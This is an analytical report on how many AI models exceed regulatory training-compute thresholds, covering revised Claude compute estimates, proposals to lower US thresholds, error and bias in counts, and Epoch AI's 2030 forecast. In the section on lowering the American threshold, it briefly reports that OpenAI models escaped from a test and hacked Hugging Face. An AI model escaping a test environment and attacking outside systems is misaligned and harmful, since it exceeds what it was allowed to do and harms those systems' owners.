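The number of chips falls by only half because an H100 works about half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones.

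Nesov had worked partly from Anthropic's profit margins, which depend on how much a model costs to run. A smaller model should be cheaper to run, so the new figures fit the same margins only if the chips are less efficient than he had assumed. He now guesses that they reach about 40% of their capacity, rather than the 60% to 70% he used before. He therefore changed the model's size, training data, number format and chip efficiency to accommodate one new fact. Other combinations would also fit it, so 7 × 10^25 FLOP is plausible but loosely supported.

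Nesov thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and possibly Opus 5 as well. He reads the statement as consistent with higher figures for Mythos, the Fable models and probably Opus 5.5. On that reading, anyone who relied on his earlier estimate would have to remove some Opus models from a count above 10^26 FLOP, but the count above 10^25 would stay the same.

### Proposals to lower the American threshold

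McCandlish argues that rules that start at 10^26 FLOP can miss powerful models. Anthropic described that threshold as a starting point when it supported California's SB 53. Since June 2026, it has proposed covering large developers' models from 10^25 FLOP. McCandlish expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and would therefore have more newly covered models. This implies that several Claude models were trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

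A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would match the EU's and cover up to 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list instead of two or three. Limiting the rules to large developers would exclude some of those models, however.

McCandlish's example of what the current threshold misses is an incident at Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked the site, and that OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Pho (2026) confirms in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply, which McCandlish blames on the compute threshold. A California State Assembly analysis does list the exclusion of models below the compute threshold among the changes that narrowed the bill before it passed. But McCandlish also says that Anthropic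 doesn't know the details of other companies' training, so it is unclear how he knows that the OpenAI models were under 10^26 FLOP.

California published a review of its AI safety laws in November 2026. The main recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would require developers to submit to independent testing during training and after release, prepare to shut a model down in an emergency, and accept limits on AI that designs its own successors. They do not include a new compute threshold. The review also recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. If those standards applied regardless of a model's training compute, the 10^26 threshold would matter less. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, lists whom to regulate among the choices California still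 has to make as it puts the law into practice.

### Compute as a first filter

One commenter, backslashN, called Anthropic's statement bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. One such proposal, called Plan A, would make advances in algorithms public, on the reasoning that every cluster large enough to exploit them would be under supervision. If a frontier model takes less compute than the plan's designers thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. Another commenter added that secret projects would be easier to run.

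Nesov is less pessimistic. He thinks whether a threshold is low enough depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Suppose Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the new methods of 2026 cut the requirement to a third. A developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5, and more to match Fable 5.2. On these assumed figures, the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP is only just low enough. Another improvement of the same size would cut the requirement to about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American threshold but still three times the EU's.

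Epoch AI also considers compute a useful proxy for capability. Anthropic's own proposal keeps compute as the first test and lowers the threshold. McCandlish wants regulators to also consider a model's capabilities and how fast AI is accelerating research, which they could do after using compute to select which models to examine.

The alternatives also have weaknesses. Pachocki favours pre-training loss partly because a lab can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. But GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, and still scored lower on Anthropic's capability index, 137 against 149. A limit based on loss alone, set between those two losses, would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Kaplan also points out that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since customers don't pay for a low loss.

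A regulator can require a developer to report its compute, but the public depends on what companies choose to publish. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to see how a lab allocates its compute, and gives a snapshot of the company's own measurements. Such figures could improve guesses like Greenblatt's, which start from a company's total compute supply. But outsiders would still need a compute figure for each training run to count the models above a threshold.

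## How much does the count change when estimates near the threshold are wrong?

Even with a compute figure for every model, the count would be uncertain, because many figures would be estimates and some would be close to a threshold. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP gives figures for 25 models. If every figure were double the true value, only 16 of those models would be above the threshold. Errors that vary randomly from model to model change the count less, because some models wrongly counted offset others wrongly left out. The calculations below are illustrations based on published estimates, not results from Epoch AI or any regulator.

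### Models on the wrong side of the threshold

The detailed results of Epoch AI's test of benchmark imputation show how an error can move a model across the threshold.

| Model | Known compute (FLOP) | Imputed compute (FLOP) | Imputed ÷ known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 72B | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
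| Llama 3.1 405B, hidden alone | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, hidden with its family | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, hidden with its family | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, hidden with its family | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

Epoch AI does not name the models in the last two rows, but they can be identified from their compute. Epoch AI's database notes give 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for Llama 3 70B, calculated from 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens.

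Only one of these six models, Llama 3.1 405B, was above 10^25 FLOP. The imputed figures give a count of three because they wrongly place Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B above the threshold. The test had little chance of revealing the opposite error, placing a model below the threshold when it was above, because only one model could have been misplaced that way.

The two results for Llama 3.1 405B use the same scores. They differ by a factor of 1.8 only because Epoch AI fitted the second set of curves without the smaller Llama 3 models.

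The "known" figure for Llama 3 70B is itself uncertain. Meta reported 6.4 million chip-hours, which gives 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips ran at 43% of peak speed, as Epoch AI assumed, and just over 10^25 if they ran at 44%. Epoch AI recorded 7.9 × 10^24, the geometric mean of the 43% estimate and one based on the model's parameters and training tokens. The second estimate is probably closer to the true figure, because it doesn't require guessing how close to peak speed the chips ran.

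### Close calls on the published list

Taking 40% of GPT-4's compute gives 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP for Inflection-2.5, but Epoch AI entered 1.0 × 10^25 because the model outperforms Inflection-2. Better performance is reasonable but not conclusive evidence of more compute, since better data or methods can also improve a model. The 40% calculation is also uncertain, because Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 is 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and 40% of that is 3.3 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25. By this calculation, Inflection-2.5 reaches the 10^25 threshold only if GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the chance of that is a little over one in three. The comparison with Inflection-2 raises the chance, perhaps to about even.

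The wording of the threshold matters for both Inflection models because Epoch AI's list includes models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, while the AI Act's presumption applies only above that amount. A model at exactly 10^25 FLOP would be on the list but not covered by the presumption.

GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, is on the list at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP with the label "high-precision". Epoch AI's notes on a later release of GLM-4 give the same figure but describe weaker evidence. Zhipu AI disclosed ten trillion training tokens, but Epoch AI found no parameter count and used an outside guess of 200 billion. If the real parameter count is below 167 billion, GLM-4 is under the 10^25 threshold.

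Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming that Mistral spent €20 million at €1.90 per chip-hour and 30% utilisation. The press report behind this estimate said Mistral spent less than €20 million. At the same price and utilisation, any amount below about €17.8 million would put the model under the 10^25 threshold.

Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, estimated at 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is much more clearly above the threshold. Epoch AI also estimated its compute from the chips used and the time per training step, and got 1.9 × 10^25. The two methods agree closely, so the true figure is unlikely to be below 10^25.

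### Recalculating the list

Six of the 25 models with figures have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP: Inflection-2, Inflection-2.5, Mistral Large, Metabrain, Pangu Ultra and GLM-4. Three more, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Nemotron-4 340B, have estimates below 2 × 10^25, so halving every estimate would remove nine models from the count.

| If every estimate is too high by a factor of | Models really at or above 10^25 FLOP |
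|---|---|
| 1 (no error) | 25 |
| 1.3 | 19 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 |

The count halves between the last two rows because six models have estimates between 3.0 and 3.8 × 10^25. These include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose compute Epoch AI estimated from test scores.

The list gives no figures for models below the threshold, so it can't show how many would join it if the estimates were too low. It can show this for 10^26 FLOP, which two models, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, are estimated to exceed. Halving every estimate would leave only Grok-3, while doubling every estimate would raise the count to six, including two models at exactly 10^26. The count above 10^26 is therefore proportionally much more sensitive to errors in the estimates.

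Developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders do, but they can also be unsure near a threshold. The European Commission accepts any estimation method if the provider judges the result accurate to within 30%. It allows this partly because providers may have to estimate compute before training is complete. An error of 30% could put any of the six models between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP on the wrong side of the threshold.

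### Adding up the chances

A simple count treats Inflection-2, at the threshold, and Grok-3, at 46 times the threshold, as equally certain to be above it. A probabilistic count assigns each model a probability of being above the threshold and adds up the probabilities. Two models that each have a 50% probability together add one to the total.

If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance for each model is

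chance = Φ(ln(estimate ÷ threshold) ÷ σ)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the errors, a measure of their typical size. Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. GPT-4o's estimate is 3.8 times the threshold, and ln(3.8) is 1.34. If σ is 1, the chance that GPT-4o is above the threshold is Φ(1.34), or 91%.

A σ of 1 means that 90% of estimates are within a factor of about 5 of the truth. This fits the imputation test, where the average error was a factor of 2.2, but it is too wide for some other estimates. For example, Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4 implies a σ of about 0.5.

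| Model | Estimate (10^25 FLOP) | Chance if σ = 1 | Chance if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 | 1.0 | 50% | 50% |
| Mistral Large | 1.1 | 54% | 58% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 | 68% | 83% |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 | 77% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 | 91% | over 99% |
| Grok-3 | 46 | over 99% | over 99% |

With a σ of 1 for all 25 models, their chances of being above the threshold add up to 19.6, so about five are probably below it. With a σ of 0.5, the sum is 21.6.

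The size of the errors could also vary with the quality of the evidence. The labels "confident", "likely" and "speculative" in Epoch AI's database correspond to σ values of about 0.67, 1.4 and 2.1. The list of 33 has its own labels, and if we match them to Epoch's in order, the sum is 19.0. The result depends little on σ because most of the doubt comes from the models closest to the threshold, whose chances of exceeding it are near 50% in every case.

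These sums still underestimate the full total because they omit the eight listed models without a compute figure and the 22 that Epoch AI could not rule out. With a σ of 1, a model estimated at 8 × 10^24 FLOP has a 41% chance of being above the 10^25 threshold, and one estimated at 5 × 10^24 has a 24% chance.

If the eight models each have an 80% chance of exceeding the threshold and the 22 each have a 20% chance, the two groups add 6.4 and 4.4 models to the expected count, for a total of about 30. With chances of 60% and 10%, the total would be 27, and with 95% and 30%, it would be 34. These percentages are guesses, but based on them, the published count of 33 seems reasonable and perhaps slightly high.

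### Why random errors inflate a simple count

Random errors don't fully cancel out in a simple count, even when as many estimates are too high as too low. There are more models just below a threshold than just above it, so errors tend to add more models to the count than they remove.

Suppose 200 models were trained with more than 5 × 10^24 FLOP, 100 of them with more than 10^25, and 50 with more than 2 × 10^25. Suppose also that compute estimates are double the true figure for a random half of the models and half the true figure for the rest. A doubled estimate exceeds 10^25 if the true figure exceeds 5 × 10^24, which adds half of the 200 models, or 100, to the count. A halved estimate exceeds 10^25 only if the true figure exceeds 2 × 10^25, which adds half of the 50 models, or 25. The count is therefore 125, when the true number is 100.

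The same reasoning gives a general formula. Suppose the number of models above a threshold C falls in proportion to C^(−a), where a larger value of a means that models thin out faster. In the example, a is 1, because doubling the threshold halves the number of models. If every estimate is f times too high, a count at C includes every model whose true compute is above C ÷ f. The count is then

true number × f^a

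When the errors differ between models, each has its own f, and the count depends on the average of f^a. If the logarithm of f follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, this average is e^(a²σ²/2). The simple count becomes

true number × e^(a²σ²/2)

The second factor is always greater than 1, so random errors make a simple count too high on average. The excess grows with the squares of a and σ.

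Astronomers have the same problem when they count objects above a given brightness or mass. Mandelbaum and Seljak derive this formula for galaxy clusters in *A robust lower limit on the amplitude of matter fluctuations*. Small clusters are much more common than large ones, so errors in estimated mass bring more clusters into a sample than they remove. Astronomers call this Eddington bias, after Arthur Eddington, whom *Statistics Meet Systematics* (2025) credits with the first methods to correct for it.

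### How large the inflation is

Kumar and Manning's data for 2023 give a rough value for a. They have 54 notable models above 10^23 FLOP, 19 above 10^24 and 4 above 10^25. Between the first two thresholds,

a = log10(54 ÷ 19) = 0.45

and between the second and third,

a = log10(19 ÷ 4) = 0.68

The number of models falls faster closer to the frontier. The next table shows how much random errors would inflate a simple count for each value of a.

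| 90% of estimates are within a factor of | σ | Inflation if a = 0.45 | Inflation if a = 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 5% | 11% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 11% | 26% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 22% | 57% |
| 31 | 2.1 | 57% | 171% |

The right-hand column is the better guide near 10^25 FLOP. With a σ of 1, simply counting the models whose estimates exceed 10^25 would give a total about a quarter too high, equal to the true number of models above roughly 7 × 10^24 FLOP. If errors were mostly within the Commission's 30% margin, the total would be less than 1% too high.

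The last row shows that a list of models based only on speculative figures could contain almost three times as many models as it should. Epoch AI marks such figures with a question mark on its graphs to warn users that they are not very precise.

The estimate of a is uncertain because the second calculation depends on only four models. With three models above 10^25 FLOP, a would be 0.80 and the inflation 38% for a σ of 1. With six, a would be 0.50 and the inflation 13%. Epoch AI's larger counts from mid-2025, 324 models above 10^23 and 33 above 10^25, give an average a of 0.50 between those thresholds.

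The formula also assumes that a is constant across the whole range of likely errors, but a varies. The list has 25 models with figures above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26, so a is about 1.1 over that range. At that value, errors with a σ of 1 would inflate a simple count by about 80%. *Statistics Meet Systematics* studies objects that don't thin out at a constant rate either, and it uses a more flexible method than the standard formula. For AI models, the best approach near the frontier would probably be a simulation that applies random errors to a realistic set of models.

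### When the correction does not apply

Dividing a simple count by the inflation factor makes sense only if the estimates are raw measurements. Benchmark imputation can produce such estimates, because it converts a score into a compute figure without adjusting for how few developers could afford a run that large.

A careful researcher might then lower an implausibly high estimate. Epoch AI's guide recommends combining benchmark evidence with other information about a developer's compute. If the revised estimate is the best guess from all the evidence, the true figure is as likely to be above it as below it. In that case the researcher has already corrected the bias, and dividing the count by 1.26 would correct it a second time.

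It would also change the count in the wrong direction, because a simple count of best guesses is already too low on average. The true figures scatter around the best guesses, and more models have estimates just below the threshold than just above it, so the count wrongly excludes more models than it wrongly includes.

The probabilistic formula, by contrast, treats each estimate as a best guess, so raw measurements must be adjusted first. The adjustment subtracts aσ² from the natural logarithm of each estimate. Mandelbaum and Seljak derive the same shift for the average mass of their clusters. With an a of 0.68 and a σ of 1, this shift almost exactly halves each estimate. A model with a raw estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would then have only about a 50% chance of being above the threshold. The sum of the chances for the 25 models would fall from 19.6 to about 15, excluding any contribution from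 models listed below the threshold.

Astronomers can likewise correct either the individual measurements or the final count, and *ATLAS 1.4 GHz Data Release 2* (2014) treats the two corrections as alternatives. *The European Large Area ISO Survey VIII* corrects each object's brightness directly, which avoids assuming how quickly the number of objects falls as brightness increases.

Epoch AI's list mixes both kinds of estimate. Its figure for Inflection-2.5 includes a judgement about the model's performance, and its figure for Gemini 1.0 Ultra combines test scores with hardware details. Its figures for GPT-4 Turbo and GLM-4-Plus come from test scores, so they are closer to raw measurements. Dividing the list's total by a single factor would therefore be a mistake. It would be better to adjust only the imputed figures, one by one.

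### Independent and shared errors

The probabilistic count gives an average, but the range around it depends on whether the errors in the estimates are independent. If they are, and σ is 1, the number of the 25 models really above 10^25 FLOP has a standard deviation of only 1.9 and about a 90% chance of being between 17 and 23.

If all 25 estimates were wrong by the same unknown factor, the average count would still be 19.6, but the 90% range would widen to 4 to 25. The uncertainty about each model is the same as when the errors are independent, but independent errors partly cancel when added together.

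The formulas for inflation also show that shared errors can change the count more than independent ones. With an a of 0.68, independent errors within a factor of 5 raise a simple count by 26%, while a shared overestimate by a factor of 2 raises it by 60%. The list roughly matches that 60%, since its 25 models are 56% more than the 16 that remain after halving the estimates. If providers all estimated their own compute with a method that gave the lowest figure within the Commission's 30% margin, the count would be about 16% too low, whereas independent errors of that size would hardly change it.

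Real errors are somewhere between these extremes, because models from one developer often share unknowns. For example, Epoch AI's figures for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 depend partly on its figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that figure is too high, the other two probably are as well. Anthropic's December 2026 statement similarly led Nesov to cut his figure for the whole Claude Opus 4 series to about a quarter of its earlier value.

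The same cut to Epoch AI's figures for five Claude models would put Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet below 10^25 FLOP. With a σ of 1, the chance that at least three of the five are below the threshold is under 1% if their errors are independent and 10% if all five share one error.

The same error can also affect estimates for several developers' models. Epoch AI estimated seven of the 25 figures from test scores, for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Zhipu AI. If more efficient training methods meant that all seven figures were double the true values, two models would drop below the threshold. If the figures were four times the true values, six would drop below it, leaving only GPT-4.5 of the seven above.

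The estimate of GPT-4's training compute is another shared source of error. The direct calculation for Inflection-2.5 starts from it, and Epoch AI also uses GPT-4 as a comparison for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a more accurate figure would improve several estimates at once. A confirmed figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would similarly improve the estimates for later Claude models, and would give Epoch AI a model from a secretive developer to use in fitting its imputation curves.

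## How does Epoch AI project the number of models to 2030?

Epoch AI published its forecast in May 2025. In its median scenario, the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP rises from about 10 at the start of 2026 to 235 at the start of 2030. Epoch AI reaches such figures in four steps:

1. It projects the compute of the largest training run in each future year.
2. It looks at how compute was spread across notable models between 2010 and 2024, measuring each model as a fraction of the largest run.
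3. It reshapes that distribution to fit an assumed number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run.
4. It draws as many models from the distribution as it expects developers to publish that year, then counts those above each threshold.

The forecast covers only notable base models with a compute estimate, so its factor-of-four warning applies to thresholds far below the frontier.

### The largest training run

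The first step multiplies three inputs:

largest training run = investment × price-performance × duration

Investment here means the purchase price of the whole computing cluster, including servers, switches and cables. That is far more than the cost of one training run, because a company can use the same cluster for many runs. Epoch AI starts its projection from about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025. For comparison, it estimates that the cluster xAI used for Grok-3 cost $4 billion.

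Price-performance is the useful computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. Epoch AI starts with the H100, which it assumes cost $24,000 to $48,000 including its share of the servers and networking. It assumes a realistic speed of about 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which could mean 16-bit numbers at 50% utilisation or 8-bit numbers at 25%. The H100 went on sale in September 2022, but Epoch AI dates it to July 2023 because models trained on a new chip have come out ten months after the chip on average. At a mid-range price of $34,000, a dollar bought about 1.5 × 10^10 FLOP/s in mid-2023. Epoch AI expects this to grow 1.3-fold a year, which gives 2.2 × 10^10 at the start of 2025 and 8.1 × 10^10 at the start of 2030.

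Duration starts at 100 days, or 8.6 million seconds, and grows by about 13% a year in the median case, reaching 184 days by 2030. The largest run at the start of 2025 should then be

(3 × 10^9) × (2.2 × 10^10) × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP

Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, released that February, is 4.6 × 10^26, so the starting point is about right. For 2030, with the median scenario's $200 billion cluster, the result is

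(2 × 10^11) × (8.1 × 10^10) × (1.59 × 10^7) ≈ 2.6 × 10^29 FLOP

These calculations use the middle of each range. Epoch AI gets its 80% intervals by running its model many times with different values.

### Three billion dollars to two hundred billion

Epoch AI describes the median scenario as a continuation of past trends, with investment growing about threefold a year. But its figures, which rise from $3 billion to $200 billion in five years, imply only 2.3-fold growth a year. Threefold growth would give $729 billion, which is closer to the aggressive scenario's $1 trillion.

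| Yearly growth in investment | Investment at the start of 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× (conservative scenario) | $30 billion | 3.9 × 10^28 |
| 2× | $96 billion | 1.2 × 10^29 |
| 2.3× (median scenario) | $200 billion | 2.6 × 10^29 |
| 3× (stated trend) | $729 billion | 9.4 × 10^29 |
| 3.2× (aggressive scenario) | $1 trillion | 1.3 × 10^30 |

Epoch AI derived the threefold figure from its trend in training compute, not from data on spending. It divided the 4.6-fold annual growth in compute by the growth in price-performance and duration, which leaves about 3.1. A later check on electricity supply led Epoch AI to cut its median investment for 2030 from roughly $300 billion to $200 billion, but even $300 billion implies only 2.5-fold growth. Threefold growth passes $200 billion in late 2028, so the numbers would fit if it lasted about four years instead of five.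 Whatever the reason, the largest run in the worked example grows 3.4-fold a year, not 4.6-fold.

The lower figure may be more realistic. A study of more than 500 AI supercomputers, which Epoch AI summarised in its newsletter around the same time, found that the hardware cost of the leading machines had only doubled each year, as in the second row of the table. Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, projects that the largest models of 2030 will need hundreds of billions of dollars and 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time of writing. A thousand times Grok 4's training compute would be about 5 × 10^29 FLOP, between the median and the stated trend.

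The mismatch probably has little effect on the count above 10^26 FLOP, because the largest training run of 2030 is thousands of times over that threshold in both cases. It has a much larger effect on the count above 10^28 FLOP.

Newer data suggest that Epoch AI was, if anything, too cautious about hardware. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, compared with 1.3-fold in the forecast. Over five years, that difference alone would double the size of the largest training run. Epoch AI also reports that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. By 2026 a single site, built by Amazon for Anthropic in New Carlisle, had capital costs of $35 billion. That figure may include buildings and power equipment, which the forecast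 leaves out, but it already exceeds what the conservative scenario allows for 2030. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that one Microsoft site will cost over $100 billion when complete.

A large data centre doesn't necessarily lead to a large training run, though. The biggest known site in November 2026 had the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At the forecast's assumed speed, it could do about 6.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, almost exactly what the median inputs imply for the start of 2027. But the largest run that Epoch AI knew of that autumn, Grok 4, was less than a tenth of that size. The investment input assumes that a developer devotes its best cluster to one run for months, but companies may prefer to use that time to serve customers or run experiments.

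Training duration has less room to exceed the forecast. Epoch AI found that training times for frontier language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, much faster than the forecast's 13%. But it also calculated that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer would do better to start later with improved chips and algorithms. Lengthening runs from 100 days to nine months would be a one-time change that multiplies compute by only 2.7.

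### From one training run to a whole year's models

To compare the other models with the largest, Epoch AI fits a trend line to the training compute of notable models from 2010 to 2024, on a logarithmic scale. It records how far each model lies above or below the line and pools the results for all 15 years. It then shifts and rescales these distances so that the largest run has a value of 1. A few models are near 1 and many are far below it.

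Pooling the years is reasonable only if the shape of the distribution stays roughly the same. Epoch AI found no clear trend in the shape but large differences between years. Using the 2010 distribution instead of the 2017 one can change the projected counts by up to a factor of two.

The third step corrects for changes in how many developers keep up with the leader. Suppose the historical distribution would put 8 (an invented figure) of a year's 162 models within a factor of ten of the largest training run, but the forecaster expects 11. Epoch AI then adjusts the distribution so that 11 models fall in that range and 151 fall below it. The total number of models and the size of the largest run stay the same.

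In the median scenario, this group grows 11% a year to 11 models in 2030, which implies six or seven in 2025. That looks about right, since by June 2025, five models announced that year had estimated training compute above a tenth of Grok-3's: Grok-3 itself, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.5, Llama 4 Behemoth and Claude Sonnet 4, which was only just above.

In the last step, a fixed threshold moves down the distribution as the largest training run grows. At the start of 2025, a model had to be within a factor of 5.7 of the largest run to exceed 10^26 FLOP. By 2030, with the median inputs, it only has to be within a factor of 2,600.

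### The three scenarios

Epoch AI varies three inputs between scenarios and holds the other three fixed.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in the largest run, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models a year, 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models within a factor of ten of the largest run, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| **Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027** | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
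| **Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030** | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| First model above 10^28 FLOP | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |

In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints. Companies finish the clusters they are already building but don't go on to build much larger ones, and only one or two developers stay at the frontier. Epoch AI had in mind a real project, a site for 400,000 Nvidia chips that it valued at about $17 billion. It acknowledges that low investment and high concentration don't necessarily go together, but it combined them to get the lowest count of models.

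In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy and earn trillions within a decade. Many developers stay near the frontier, and their models make up 18% of each year's notable models, compared with 7% in the median scenario and 4% in the conservative one.

Epoch AI calls the outer scenarios "plausible extremes" and gives no probability that the outcome will fall between them, so the range from 61 to 528 is not a prediction interval. Its charts show an 80% interval around each scenario, but these intervals reflect uncertainty only in the three inputs that don't vary between scenarios.

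### Why growth slows in the median scenario

The median count above 10^26 FLOP is about 10 by the start of 2026, 30 by 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. It roughly triples in each of the first two years, then takes two years to triple again. Comparing the new models in each period with the total number drawn explains this slowdown. The totals below are calculated backwards from 162 models in 2030, using growth of 18% a year.

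| Period | Notable models drawn | New models above 10^26 FLOP | Share above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 71 | 10 | 14% |
| 2026 | 84 | 20 | 24% |
| 2027 | 99 | 50 | 51% |
| 2028 and 2029 | 254 | 155 | 61% |

At first the count rises quickly because a growing share of models passes the threshold. That can't go on once most of them do, and from then on the count can grow little faster than the number of notable models. (Epoch AI isn't quite consistent about that number. Elsewhere in the forecast, it extrapolates the same 18% trend to 140 models in 2030 instead of 162, a difference of about one year's growth.)

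The same thing happens later at higher thresholds. Models above 10^27 FLOP appear about a year after the first ones above 10^26, and there are over 100 of them by 2030.

### The path for 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI plots its projection for the EU's upper threshold, 10^25 FLOP, in a chart and an interactive tool but gives no figures for it. The count can be estimated roughly from the projection for 10^26 FLOP. If frontier training compute keeps growing tenfold every 18 months, 10^25 FLOP should be as far behind the frontier at any date as 10^26 FLOP will be 18 months later. There are also about 22% fewer models a year at the earlier date, so the later 10^26 count has to be reduced by 22% to give the earlier 10^25 count.

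| Date | Rough median count above 10^25 FLOP | Taken from the 10^26 count for |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 23 | start of 2027 (30) |
| Mid-2026 | 62 | start of 2028 (80) |
| Mid-2028 | 183 | start of 2030 (235) |

The first row is close to the 25 models with compute figures on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, which suggests that the shortcut works reasonably well. It can't give a count for 2030, because the forecast stops there, but that count must lie between 235 and about 530. The lower bound is the number of models above 10^26 FLOP, all of which are also above 10^25. The upper bound is every notable model drawn from 2025 on, plus those already over the threshold. A count over 300 seems likely. By then, the 10^25 count will depend mostly on how many notable models there are and will be of little use for identifying who is at the frontier.

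### Which inputs matter most

Epoch AI tested which assumptions affect the results most by moving one input at a time from its lowest to its highest value and recording how much the number of models above 10^26 FLOP changed.

The most important input in the early years is the number of models near the largest run, because only those models can reach 10^26 FLOP. By 2030 this input hardly matters, because the frontier is so far above the threshold that most of the models counted are nowhere near the frontier. The total number of models becomes more important over the same period, for the reason shown in the table of yearly shares, and the shape of the distribution matters throughout.

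Investment has a smaller effect, and price-performance and duration have almost none. Epoch AI attributes this to its uncertainty about investment in 2030, which spans a factor of about 300, compared with 3 to 10 for the other two. The scenarios' investment values, $30 billion and $1 trillion, are only a factor of 33 apart, but the ranking would be the same.

All of this applies to 10^26 FLOP. Investment must matter a great deal at 10^28, which the conservative scenario doesn't reach until 2029. At 10^25, it should matter even less than at 10^26. The elaborate first step therefore has little effect on the forecast for the EU's 10^25 threshold, and that forecast depends mainly on a simple extrapolation of how many notable models developers will publish.

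### The check on electricity supply

The scenarios specify only the largest run, but developers would also need hardware for the other models. In the median scenario, a year's notable models together use about five times as much compute as the largest one. Epoch AI added up each year's projected FLOP, calculated how many of the best available chips it would take to do that much work in a year, and multiplied by the power each chip needs to get the total power required.

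An early version of the scenarios required an unreasonable amount of electricity in 2030. Epoch AI therefore cut investment in the aggressive scenario from about $2 trillion to $1 trillion, and also cut it in the median scenario. With these cuts, training in the median scenario would need about 50 gigawatts in 2030, roughly what Pennsylvania's power stations can generate in summer. Epoch AI expected the world's AI data centres to have about 100 gigawatts in total by then, so training would use about half.

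The aggressive scenario still needs 700 gigawatts of power. That matches the highest projection Epoch AI could find, from the research organisation RAND, and would leave almost nothing for running the models once trained. The hardware would cost up to $13 trillion, nearly half of US GDP. Epoch AI calls this scenario "plausible but unlikely", but even that seems too optimistic, so its count of 528 models is better treated as an upper limit.

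Newer data make the median more plausible. Epoch AI used an estimate of 11 gigawatts for AI data centre capacity in 2024. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, puts capacity at 29.6 gigawatts in 2025. The two figures may not cover the same facilities, but from 29.6 gigawatts, capacity would need to grow only 36% a year to reach 100 gigawatts by the start of 2030.

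### What Epoch AI's staff expected

On 24 March 2025, 13 Epoch AI staff members forecast the investment in the largest training run in 2028 and the number of models near the largest run in 2027. Each gave a median and the 10th and 90th percentiles. The scenarios pass close to the average forecasts.

This is weak support, because Epoch AI used the staff forecasts in designing the scenarios. It also drew on an older round from July 2024, in which the staff's high-end forecasts averaged 25 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026. Epoch AI set the aggressive scenario's 18% share of models near the frontier largely to agree with that number. The exercise shows that the scenarios reflect what Epoch AI's researchers believed, but it isn't an outside check.

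### The backtests

The backtests are better evidence. Epoch AI fitted its projection model to data up to 2022, predicted how many new AI models would exceed each of four high thresholds in 2024, and compared the predictions with its database. The predictions were off by 5 models on average. When it used data only up to 2019, before GPT-3, the average error was 8.5 models.

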